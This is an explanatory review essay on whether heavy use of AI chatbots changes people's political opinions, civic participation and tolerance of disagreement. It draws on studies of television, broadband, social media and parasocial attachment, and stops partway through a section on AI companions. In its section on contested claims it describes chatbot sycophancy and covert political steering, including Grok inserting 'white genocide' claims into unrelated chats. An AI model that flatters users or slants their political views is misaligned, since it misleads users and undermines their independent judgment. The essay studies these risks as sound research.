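# Does heavy use of AI chatbots change people's political views and civic behaviour?

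## The question and the terms it needs

AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Replika, are computer programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. More than a billion people now use them, mostly for practical things, though some also treat a chatbot as a friend or adviser. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether regular use changes people's political opinions, how much they vote and take part in public life, and how well they get on with people who disagree with them.

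People asked much the same question about television, broadband and social media. No published study appears to have tracked the votes or opinions of heavy chatbot users over several years. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from related research, such as experiments that last a few weeks, one-time surveys, and studies of earlier media.

Chatbot use is hard to study partly because it is private. Researchers can collect social media posts, but a chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, and the company that runs the chatbot keeps the record. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used three large collections of conversations that are open to researchers. One came from users of a service who agreed to release their chats, another from people who accepted the terms of a site for comparing models, and the third from people who published links to their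 own conversations. These people may not talk to chatbots the way everyone else does. Surveys avoid that problem, but their results depend on how the question is asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, gives a range of 8% to 40% for the share of US adults who have used AI for election information.

People also choose whether to use a chatbot, how much to use it and for what. Someone who spends every evening with a companion app probably differed from their neighbours before installing it, so the app may not have caused a later difference in voting.

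Chatbots also keep changing. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) described most chatbots as generic, and OpenAI was still testing a version of ChatGPT that remembered a user's earlier conversations. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Princeton group was asking people to put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and then off. Even a sound trial from 2024 may therefore describe a product that nobody uses any more.

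### What counts as heavy reliance

Public discussion of "heavy" chatbot users tends to conflate how much people use a chatbot, how hard they find it to stop, and whether they turn to it instead of other people. A programmer may exchange two hundred messages a day with a chatbot, then close it at six and go to a parish council meeting. Someone else may send only ten a day, all about a failing marriage that she used to discuss with her sister.

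The amount of use is the easiest of these to measure, though researchers often measure it crudely. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked people how often they used each of 13 chatbots, on an eight-point scale from "never" to "multiple times per day", and kept the highest answer. On this scale, a person who asks three quick questions a day scores the same as someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day.

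Suh and colleagues define problematic AI use, which centres on difficulty in stopping, as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. Their questionnaire is based on older ones about gaming and smartphones and covers matters such as preoccupation, lost sleep and hiding one's use from others. They stress that heavy use can remain purposeful and controlled. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) likewise classifies real conversations under rules that do not count even an exchange of more than a hundred messages on a complex task as a sign of dependency by itself.

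It is harder to tell whether a chatbot has replaced people, because that depends on what the user would have done otherwise. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, distinguishes chatbots that lead users to human help from those that take its place. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, count emotional reliance as a problem once it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. That definition covers both difficulty in stopping ("compulsive") and replacement ("exclusive"). Combining them is reasonable for a study of harm but awkward for a study of politics, where the two may have quite different consequences.

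For the political question, heavy reliance means using a chatbot often and turning to it for things one would otherwise take to people or other sources. It does not require distress or loss of control. A man who asks a chatbot how to object to a planning decision, when he would once have asked a neighbour, has one fewer conversation with a neighbour, even if his habits are healthy. Companion use is the narrower practice of using a chatbot for friendship, emotional support or personal advice.

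### Three outcomes

Political opinions are the positions people take on policies, parties and candidates. A typical question comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, which asked people after the 2024 election whether they favour or oppose government efforts to reduce the income gap between the richest and poorest households (ANES, 2025). The seven possible answers ran from "favor a great deal" to "oppose a great deal". The average answer can move toward one end of such a scale, or people can move away from the middle in both directions. If half the sample moves one step toward "favor" and the other half one step toward "oppose", the average stays the same, even though the public may be further apart.

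Civic engagement covers voting, volunteering, contacting officials, joining groups, protesting and discussing public affairs. Official statistics use a similarly broad list. For example, *The Current Population Survey Civic Engagement and Volunteering Supplement* (2024), which AmeriCorps, the US agency for national service, produces with the Census Bureau, includes attending public meetings and talking with neighbours about social issues. The ANES question on voting begins with a statement that many people could not vote because they were ill, unregistered or short of time, which makes it easier to admit not voting. It then offers four answers from "I did not vote" to "I am sure I voted", including "I usually vote, but didn't this time".

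Tolerance of disagreement is the willingness to hear, talk with and respect the rights of people who hold opposing views. The classic survey items date from a 1954 study by Samuel Stouffer, and Smith (2009), in *A Review of the Stouffer Civil Liberties Items*, reprints their modern wording. One asks whether a person who is against all churches and religion should be allowed to make a speech against them in the respondent's own community. That item measures respect for rights, but someone who would allow the speech may still dislike talking with opponents. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Dismal Views of the Nation’s Politics* has a more direct question about such conversations: are political conversations with people you disagree with generally "stressful and frustrating" or "interesting and informative"?

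Affective polarization is closely related to intolerance, and researchers measure it far more often. It is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. ANES respondents rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where 50 is neither warm nor cold. A conservative who gives conservatives 80 and liberals 30 has a gap of 50 points. The gap measures dislike, which does not always make people want to silence someone.

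### Five contested claims

Steering is the claim that chatbots move opinions toward the positions they argue for. The slant may come from a company's deliberate instructions or as a by-product of training, and users may mistake a one-sided selection of facts for neutral information. Summerfield and colleagues point out that even a weak bias could shift the distribution of beliefs when very many people consult the same few systems. The fear of deliberate steering has a well-known precedent from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). If steering happens on a large scale, users' opinions should move toward the chatbot's arguments whichever side the users started on, and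 the users of two chatbots with opposite slants should drift apart. The movement should be greatest on the topics the chatbot discusses.

Hardening works through agreement. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to affirm users whether or not they are right. Summerfield and colleagues trace this to a stage of training in which people rate replies and tend to reward those that echo their own views. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) pairs sycophancy with personalisation, in which the system adjusts its replies to what it has learned about the user. People who are regularly told they are right may grow surer of themselves and more irritated by objections. If so, liberals should become more liberal and conservatives more conservative, with little change in the average. Thermometer gaps should also widen, and more people should call political disagreement stressful.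 The effect should be strongest among people who use chatbots most and discuss politics with them.

Displacement is the claim that chatbots replace the human contact that civic life depends on. People often vote or volunteer because somebody they know asked them to, and much of their cross-cutting exposure (contact with political views that differ from their own) comes from colleagues and relatives they did not choose for their politics. Hours with a chatbot could crowd out this contact even if the user never discusses politics with it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) raises the related worry that chatbots will replace real-life relationships, and Nguyen and colleagues list shrinking social networks and reduced participation among the possible social harms.

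If chatbot use reduces civic participation by displacing human contact, contact should decline first. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Civic Engagement & Volunteerism Questionnaire* (2021) already includes suitable questions on how often people talked to or spent time with friends and family over the past year, and how often they discussed political, societal or local issues. The effect depends heavily on what people give up to use chatbots, since time taken from television would not reduce time with friends.

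Moderation is the hopeful claim that chatbots inform people and pull them toward the centre. Many chatbots answer a contested political question by laying out several positions, and Summerfield and colleagues suggest that this could expose users to a range of legitimate opinions in a way that social media has not. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) notes that disagreeing with other people carries social risks that discourage it, and that talking to an AI removes much of that risk. Signs of moderation would be better knowledge of the issues, opinions that move inward from both ends of the scale, and narrower thermometer gaps.

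Hardening and moderation predict opposite changes on the same measures, which makes them easy to test against each other. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, outlines a six-month experiment with three groups. One would have no designated chatbot, another would use one freely, and a third would use the same model under standing instructions to present several perspectives. If the free users end up more extreme than those with the balanced version, that points to agreeable mirroring. If both chatbot groups end up less polarised than the group with no designated chatbot, that points to moderation.

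Assistance, the claim that chatbots make civic tasks easier and so raise participation, has the least to do with opinions. Many of a citizen's dealings with the state involve forms, eligibility rules, complaints and appeals. Zu argues that chatbots make it easier to ask a question, draft a letter, or translate and summarise a document. They take on requests that people might once have typed into a search engine, looked up on an official website, taken to a helpful acquaintance or never made. One would expect more letters to officials and more completed applications, and perhaps higher turnout, with the largest gains among people who find official language hardest. The requests people would never have made matter most, because they add participation. A request that would have gone to a human helper may add none, and may even count as displacement. Assistance and displacement could also cancel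 out, so unchanged turnout would not show that chatbots have no effect.

Sceptics doubt that any of these effects is large enough to matter. Velez and colleagues make this argument about persuasion. Most experiments pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that has been told to change their minds. In everyday use, few people raise any given political topic, and a chatbot that brings one up unprompted risks annoying its users. Velez and colleagues also give reasons why experiments might underestimate the effect, since people may trust a familiar chatbot more than an unfamiliar one in a survey, and a real one can repeat itself over weeks. If the sceptics are right, trials of ordinary use should find changes close to zero, even if a single paid conversation changes people's views a good deal. Whether a change is large enough to matter depends on the stakes, since a shift of half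 a percentage point in a party's vote would go unnoticed in daily life but could decide a close election.

### How researchers express the size of an effect

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and give 500 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. At the end of the study, everyone rates their support for a tax on millionaires from 0 to 100. The figures below are invented.

| Group | People | Average support without the chatbot | Average support at the end |
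|---|---|---|---|
| Has access and uses it | 300 | 54 | 59 |
| Has access but never opens it | 200 | 44 | 44 |
| Everyone with access | 500 | 50 | 53 |
| Comparison group, no access | 500 | 50 | 50 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose the average is 50 points and the SD is 25. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 25 and 75. Researchers can compare studies that used different scales by dividing each effect by its study's SD, since a three-point change is much larger on a seven-point scale than on a hundred-point one.

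The intent-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as the lottery formed them, which is 53 minus 50, or 3 points. That is 0.12 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The average has to include the 200 people who never opened the chatbot. The comparison group also contains people who would have ignored the offer, but nobody can identify them, so dropping such people from only one group would make the groups no longer comparable.

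To estimate the effect on actual users, researchers divide the 3 points by the share who took up the offer, 60%, and get 5 points, or 0.20 SD. This is valid only if the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. In this example, it also requires that nobody in the comparison group uses a chatbot, which is hard to meet now that so many people have one on their phones.

Suppose there had been no lottery, and the researchers had surveyed the 500 people with access and compared users with non-users. They would have found 59 for users and 44 for non-users, a gap of 15 points or 0.60 SD, which is three times the true effect on users. The other 10 points come from selection, meaning differences between users and non-users that existed before the use began. Selection can also hide an effect or reverse its sign. If lonely people seek out companion chatbots, companion users will look lonelier than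 everyone else even if the chatbots help them.

In a panel study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly, so they can subtract the difference between chatbot users and non-users that existed at the start. They still have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. For example, a woman who loses her job may start using a chatbot and stop going to union meetings in the same month. If the researchers don't ask about her job, they will attribute her absence to the chatbot.

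## Studies of television, broadband and social media

People who bought a television early differed from people who waited, and the same is true of broadband and Facebook. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which access did not depend on the user's own choice. For television and broadband, they have used differences in access caused by hills and old telephone wires. For social media, they have mostly run experiments, paying randomly chosen users to leave or changing what appeared on their screens.

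### Television and broadband

Some American cities got their first television station more than ten years after others. Part of that gap was accidental, because the government banned new stations during the Second World War and then froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these delays to compare 3,081 counties between 1940 and 1972. He estimates that television cut turnout in off-year elections (congressional elections with no presidential race) by 2 percent per decade, about half of the off-year decline since the 1950s. His estimate for presidential years was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

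Gentzkow attributes the fall in turnout to television drawing people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, especially about local races. Use of both fell sharply where television arrived. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, and the difference was clearest for congressional races. Gentzkow also reasoned that a station serving many congressional districts could give each race only thin coverage, so turnout in its area should have fallen further. It did in off-years, but in presidential years the number of districts made no difference. This loss of local political news is different from the loss of human company that people fear from chatbots.

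Television's effect on turnout varied by country. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) combines data on the spread of television across Norway in the 1960s and 1970s with four decades of municipal voting records, and finds that public television increased turnout. In *Media and Polarization*, Campante and Hojman (2013) found that television lowered both turnout and polarization in the United States, whereas radio had raised turnout.

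Those studies treat television as a whole, but an Italian case isolates entertainment viewing, which is closer to how many people use a companion chatbot. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial network, later called Mediaset, that showed soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows, and no news until 1991. It reached about half the population in 1985 and nearly everyone by 1990. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, calculated the 1985 signal in each municipality and compared it with the signal the same transmitters would have delivered over flat, empty ground. The difference depends on the hills in between, whose shape has little to do with politics. They then compared towns within the same small area.

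Where the Mediaset signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1985, Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, won 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994, when he first stood. The advantage lasted through five elections and disappeared in 2013, when the same towns gave extra support to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. These effects came from a modest difference in exposure, an average of seven years of Mediaset during the 1980s compared with four.

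In election surveys from 1994 to 2013, the effect was 7.8 points among people who had been under ten in 1985 and 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older, with no detectable effect among the ages in between. These two groups also watched the most television. The older group became attached to the network and were 17 points more likely to watch its news once it began broadcasting some. That news favoured Berlusconi. The younger group scored lower on numeracy and literacy tests when they grew up. As adults they were also 13 points less likely to say they were interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association, though the data fit a fall in membership of anywhere from about 1 point to about 19. Turnout did not fall. The estimates for the six elections are all slightly positive, but only the one for 2013 is distinguishable from zero.

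Slanted news has a more direct effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the arrival of the Fox News cable channel in American towns and estimated that the channel convinced 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican.

The best evidence that a medium displaced civic life comes from British broadband, which long ran over copper telephone wires. The signal weakens with distance from the local exchange, the building where a neighbourhood's lines meet. Engineers laid out the network in the 1930s for voice calls, whose quality did not depend on that distance. In *Broadband Internet and social capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) matched the map of exchanges to panel data from 1997 to 2017. Before broadband spread, distance from the exchange did not predict changes in people's civic habits. After 2005, people living 1.8 kilometres closer were 4.7 percent less likely to take part in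 any civic organisation, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points on a base of 28%.

Participation in voluntary, environmental and scouting groups combined fell by 7.8%. Political parties had the largest proportional fall, a little over half a percentage point when fewer than 3% of people took part in one. Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people saw their friends. Broadband seems to have reduced the time people spent on committees and volunteering without affecting their close relationships.

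The link between distance and broadband is weak. Each extra kilometre lowered the share of people who reported having broadband at home by only half a percentage point, but raised membership by 0.7 points. If the result is right, most of the effect on membership must have come from faster connections among people who were already online. Geraci and colleagues regard the answers about broadband as unreliable, because many households with slow lines thought they had broadband. They also cite a study of East Germany that found no significant effect on civic life. They tentatively suggest that the results differ because Germans used the internet more for community affairs and keeping in touch, while Britons used it more for entertainment and shopping.

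The effect can also change direction as people find new uses for a medium. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) followed Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013 and found that broadband substantially lowered turnout in parliamentary elections until 2008. Broadband also helped local protest groups organise online. After those groups formed the Five Star Movement and stood for parliament, the turnout loss largely reversed.

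### Paying people to leave Facebook

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to give up a service for a time. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who gave up Facebook spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less polarised and felt somewhat happier.

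Nejla Asimovic and colleagues ran a similar trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2019, during the week around the annual remembrance of the Srebrenica genocide. Taking a break from Facebook worsened people's view of other ethnic groups, though the researchers had expected it to improve. The effect seemed to depend on how mixed the participants' home areas were. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one group, Facebook may be the main place where people meet members of other groups, so leaving it removes that contact. The trial lasted one week and included 556 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

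By far the largest trial took place in 2020, when university researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block publication, and the researchers had the final say on the analysis. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off one of the two services for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison covers five weeks. The 2020 figures below are effects on people who stayed off, which are larger than the effects of being offered the $150 (intent-to-treat effects). Issue polarization is the gap between the two parties' supporters on policy questions.

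| Trial | People randomised | Time away | Attitudes | Knowledge of the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US, 2018 | 2,897 | 4 weeks | Issue polarization down 0.10 SD; affective polarization down 0.06 SD, within the range of chance | Down |
| Facebook, Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 556 | 1 week | Lower regard for other ethnic groups | Down |
| Facebook, US, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks | Affective polarization down 0.03 SD, not significant; no significant change in issue polarization | Down 0.10 SD |
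| Instagram, US, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks | Affective polarization down 0.03 SD, not significant; no significant change in issue polarization | No significant change in overall knowledge |

Voting did not change detectably in 2020 either. The results rule out a rise or fall in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points. Other political participation fell by 0.17 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.09 SD among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. People who left Facebook also became less likely to believe some false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but their overall improvement in telling true stories from false ones was not statistically significant.

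People who kept using Facebook spent about 43 minutes a day on its mobile app. Those who gave it up spent about 11 of those minutes on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, and the rest on activities that the researchers did not track. Participants reported getting political information 26 times a week from all sources, and leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced that by about one. Election news was widespread during the trial, which may be why it found less of an effect than the 2018 trial.

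### Changing what people see

Other trials keep people on the platform but change their feed, the posts that the platform selects for each user. In 2018 Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative news outlets, choosing the side at random. The offers changed which news sites people visited. People who received news from the other side became a little less hostile to the opposing party, but their opinions on political issues did not change. Levy also found that Facebook was less likely to show people posts from outlets on the other side, even after they had subscribed to those outlets.

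Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists three feed experiments that ran alongside the 2020 deactivation trial. In the first, Andrew Guess and colleagues spent three months showing more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. In the second, the same group removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced their knowledge of the news but did not significantly change their opinions. In the third, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount that more than 23,000 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. This had no detectable effect on any of eight planned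 measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. A Cato Institute research brief on another 2020 study concludes that political advertising on Facebook and Instagram had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes.

Two newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, complicate these findings. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published a trial that used a browser extension, so they did not need the company's cooperation. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down the feed. Over ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The hostility of posts may matter more than whose posts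 people see, which is what Nyhan and colleagues had changed.

In the other experiment, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users of X to either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks during 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved toward conservative positions, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Affective polarization did not change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift in their positions. Gauthier and colleagues attributed the difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

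If that explanation holds, the 2020 experiments that took something away could have found no effect from switching off a feed even if switching it on had changed people. They recruited people who had already used the platforms for years, and any effect of those years on their views or habits may not disappear in three months.

### A reminder to vote

The clearest evidence that social media can raise participation comes from an experiment that Robert Bond and colleagues reported in 2012. On the day of the November 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed some 60 million American adults a message that encouraged them to vote, offered an "I Voted" button, and displayed the profile pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message.

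The researchers then matched a sample of users to public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without the faces made no difference. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, mostly close ones.

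An effect of 0.39 points is tiny for any one person, and the 2020 deactivation trial could not have detected it even with more than 35,000 participants. An ordinary trial also cannot detect the indirect part of the effect, because it compares individuals and assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's behaviour.

### Why surveys find more than experiments

Surveys that compare heavy and light users of a medium tend to find larger differences in political attitudes than experiments do, partly because of selection. In the Italian study, for example, a simple comparison of towns with stronger and weaker Mediaset signals gives a difference of 2.9 points in Forza Italia's 1994 vote. But Mediaset had reached richer and more developed places first, and when Durante and colleagues compared towns within the same small areas, the difference fell to 0.9 points. They had transmitter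 records and a map of the mountains. A typical survey of media use has only a few questions about age, income and education, so adjusting for the answers will remove less of the original difference.

Most surveys also rely on people's own reports of how much they use a medium and what they do in politics. Someone who follows politics closely may remember both better, or exaggerate both, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. And political attitudes can affect media use, since people who are already angry about politics go looking for political posts.

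The two methods also estimate different things. A survey compares a person who has spent ten years on Facebook with one who never joined. A deactivation trial compares two people who have both used it for ten years, one of whom has just left for five weeks. The second difference should be smaller even if surveys had no error.

Critics of the short trials argue that the effects people worry about are slow, or spread through society. Gentzkow's estimate for television, 2 percent of turnout per decade, would come to about 0.02 percent in five weeks if it built up evenly. No affordable trial could detect that, though it would add up over a generation. Allcott and colleagues make a related concession about their 2020 study, that removing a platform from many people at once, or altogether, could change how everyone gets information and what news outlets cover. Economists call these general equilibrium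 effects. A woman who leaves Facebook for six weeks still talks to friends who read it and watches news programmes made by people who read it. If the platform has made politics nastier for everyone, both groups in the trial are affected, and comparing them will not reveal the change.

The 2020 results also look larger when compared with the long-run trend. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Leaving Facebook for five weeks reduced it by 0.031 SD, or about a year and a half of that growth. The reduction did not meet their threshold for significance, and the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

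The slow effects that critics describe may not build up, because people adapt, lose interest or hear the other side. Durante and colleagues warn that it is a substantial assumption that each year of Mediaset added the same amount. Studies of television and broadband also miss any change that reached the whole country at once, because they compare places that got the medium early or in good quality with places that did not. Piccardi and colleagues changed thermometer scores in ten days, so a few weeks is not always too short to change political feelings.

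The trials of 2018 and 2020 are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary social media use keeps people much more hostile than they would be after a few weeks away from it. They are weak evidence about slow changes in habits. The clearest losses in the longer studies were in habits such as voting in minor elections, joining associations and taking an interest in politics, which are the outcomes a six-week trial is least suited to measure.

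### What carries over to chatbots

The most useful lesson is to ask what chatbot use replaces. As Americans replaced newspapers with television, turnout in off-year elections fell. Fast broadband in Britain reduced participation in organisations but did not affect friendships. If chatbots have the same effect as British broadband, a study that measures only loneliness and time with friends could miss the decline in civic participation.

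The age at which people start using chatbots probably matters too. In Italy, television's lasting effects on civic habits appeared only among people who had first watched as young children, and took a decade or more to appear in voting. The 2020 trials recruited only adults who already had accounts, so they could not measure the effects of childhood exposure. A trial of adult chatbot users would have the same limitation. A trial that only took chatbots away would also miss their effects if these persist after use stops, as those of the ranked feed on X did. Researchers have nonetheless used this deactivation design to study AI.

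The method used in the television and broadband studies will be hard to repeat for chatbots. Those studies relied on transmitters and copper wires bringing the technology to some towns years before others, but most people got chatbots through phones and computers they already owned.

Many of social media's political effects depend on an audience, which a private conversation with a chatbot lacks. Posting accounts for a large part of the political participation that people gave up when they left social media in 2020, and chatbot users have no equivalent to it. Facebook's 2010 voting message raised turnout only when it showed the faces of friends who had voted. A chatbot can remind people that it is election day, but it cannot ordinarily show them which of their friends have voted. It also doesn't put them in contact with people from other groups, as Facebook may have done for some users in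 Bosnia.

Chatbots have no feed of peers, so the reassuring results about like-minded sources do not settle whether chatbots harden opinions. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of posts users saw from sources that shared their politics, but those posts were not replies to them. A chatbot can agree with what a person has just said, and do so every time.

Personalised replies also undermine the simplest way of measuring an effect, which is to look at town vote counts. Everyone who watched Fox News saw the same programmes, so a slant toward one party showed up in the votes of towns that received the channel. Two neighbours who use the same chatbot may get answers that lean in opposite directions, and the effects could cancel out in the town's vote.

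## Studies of attachment to media figures and of loneliness

The closest older parallel to friendship with a chatbot is the fondness audiences develop for particular performers. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described it in a 1956 essay, arguing that radio and television give "the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer". Researchers now use the term parasocial relationship for the one-sided bond a person feels with a media figure who does not know them.

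Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* explains that these interactions are one-sided because the performer can reach the viewer but the viewer's reaction cannot reach the performer. Horton and Wohl thought the illusion of interaction grew stronger when performers spoke directly to the audience and seemed to adjust to its replies. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* gives the example of someone who talks back to a nightly news anchor, misses the anchor on days off, and trusts the anchor's account of events more than a stranger's. If that trust extends to politics, a familiar media figure could change minds that an unfamiliar one would not.

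### Minority characters on television

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that, under the right conditions, personal contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice. Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes suggested in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (2005) that contact through a screen could do the same. Viewers who come to know and like a gay character, for example, might think better of gay men in general, especially if they know few gay people themselves.

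Their best test randomly divided 160 students into four groups. Two groups watched 135 minutes of *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a makeover show with five gay hosts, and then answered questions about gay men. The other two answered before watching anything. Half the viewers and half the non-viewers had also filled in a questionnaire at least two weeks earlier, so the researchers could check whether answering it changed anyone's views, which it did not. Among students who weren't given the early questionnaire, viewers scored 55.9 on an acceptance scale from 10 to 70 and non-viewers scored 48.7, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

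In a smaller trial, 61 students saw either an 80-minute show by the comedian Eddie Izzard, who performed in women's clothes, or a lecture on public speaking. Acceptance of male transvestites, the term Izzard used on stage, rose by six points among those who saw the show and hardly changed among those who saw the lecture. A third study followed 174 students who watched the drama *Six Feet Under* over five weeks as part of a course. Their attitudes toward gay men also improved, but the study had no control group.

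All the participants were students. In the two randomised trials they answered right after watching, so the results don't show how long the change lasted. It is also unclear how much of the change came from attachment. In the *Queer Eye* trial, students who liked the hosts more tended to change more, with correlations of around 0.3, but in the Izzard trial the size of the change was unrelated to any measure of liking. Some questions in the Izzard trial were about facts mentioned in the routine, such as whether most transvestites are heterosexual, so part of the change in beliefs may be memory of what was said.

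Later work has not settled the question. Yao, Ellithorpe and colleagues (2023), in *Tidying Up Attitudes, Queer Eye Style*, found that liking explained part of the link between watching *Queer Eye* and attitudes toward gay men. But getting to know a person on screen was associated with both more positive and more negative attitudes toward Asian women.

### Following online creators for five months

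A bond has little time to form in a single viewing session. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer trial for *How social media creators shape mass politics*, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged most of them to follow five creators they did not already follow.

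For each participant, an algorithm picked the five best-suited creators from one of three pools of 20. Creators in the first pool mostly made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or history, and occasionally made one with a progressive policy message. The second pool covered news and politics from a progressive and often partisan standpoint. The third pool was a placebo, with almost no politics. Two other groups were assigned no creators. One received progressive messages by text and email every two weeks, and the other received nothing.

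Few people will watch something for months just because a researcher recommends it, so the team also randomised the incentive. Some participants got only the recommendation, and others got a dollar for each creator they followed. The rest could earn $20 every two weeks by answering quiz questions about the creators' non-political content. The main results come from comparing this quiz group, with roughly 360 people assigned to each pool, with about 725 people who received nothing. The quiz group watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator.

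Around election time, people assigned to either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than those of the placebo group. In January, when participants could direct donations to causes, the two progressive groups favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison groups did. Followers of the political creators were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris.

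Part of the gap with the placebo group arose because that group moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes increased everyone's time on social media by about 10% while conservative content was doing well there. Some of the researchers help run the programme that paid the mostly apolitical creators to make their policy videos, though those researchers had no access to the data.

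The trial found no effect on voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activities, although the researchers had predicted that participation would rise. They point out that turnout in 2024 was already unusually high, which left fewer people to mobilise.

Chmel and colleagues also argue that trust made the messages more persuasive. The mostly apolitical creators published about a sixth as many political videos as the political ones, yet they changed policy views by about as much, and participants rated them more informative and trustworthy. Diminishing returns could also explain the similar effects, since a person's tenth video on health care costs probably changes their views less than the first. The effects were largest among people who felt most connected to their creators, but the trial did not randomise that feeling, and those people may have watched more closely.

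The text messages would be a cleaner test of how much the messenger matters, because they covered the same issues. They generally had smaller effects, but the people who received them weren't paid to study them, so the difference reflects both trust and attention.

Other studies of creators have found less influence. Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, found no change in attitudes after a month-long field experiment with college students. Trust may also depend on the creator avoiding politics. Chmel and colleagues cite a study in which long-time commenters on Instagram influencers' posts disengaged when those influencers began posting about the conflict between Israel and Hamas.

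### How common attachment to chatbots is

Attachment to chatbots is already common in the United States, though how common depends on the definition. The main source is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. According to the university's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users online from 18 to 22 May 2026, and 1,000 people who used AI socially or emotionally answered the detailed questions.

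To find those people, the survey first asked who used systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot at least occasionally. It then asked whether they had used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes:

- to amuse or entertain themselves
- to share thoughts and experiences
- to ask for advice on personal matters
- for companionship when lonely
- to discuss their feelings
- to roleplay situations they might face
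- for romantic chat

Anyone who chose at least one counted as a companion user. Companion users made up 27% of adult internet users and 66% of those who used AI daily.

Entertainment was the most common of the seven uses, so 27% is too high an estimate of companion use in the narrower sense of seeking friendship, support or advice. About 20% of companion users, or roughly 5% of all adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely.

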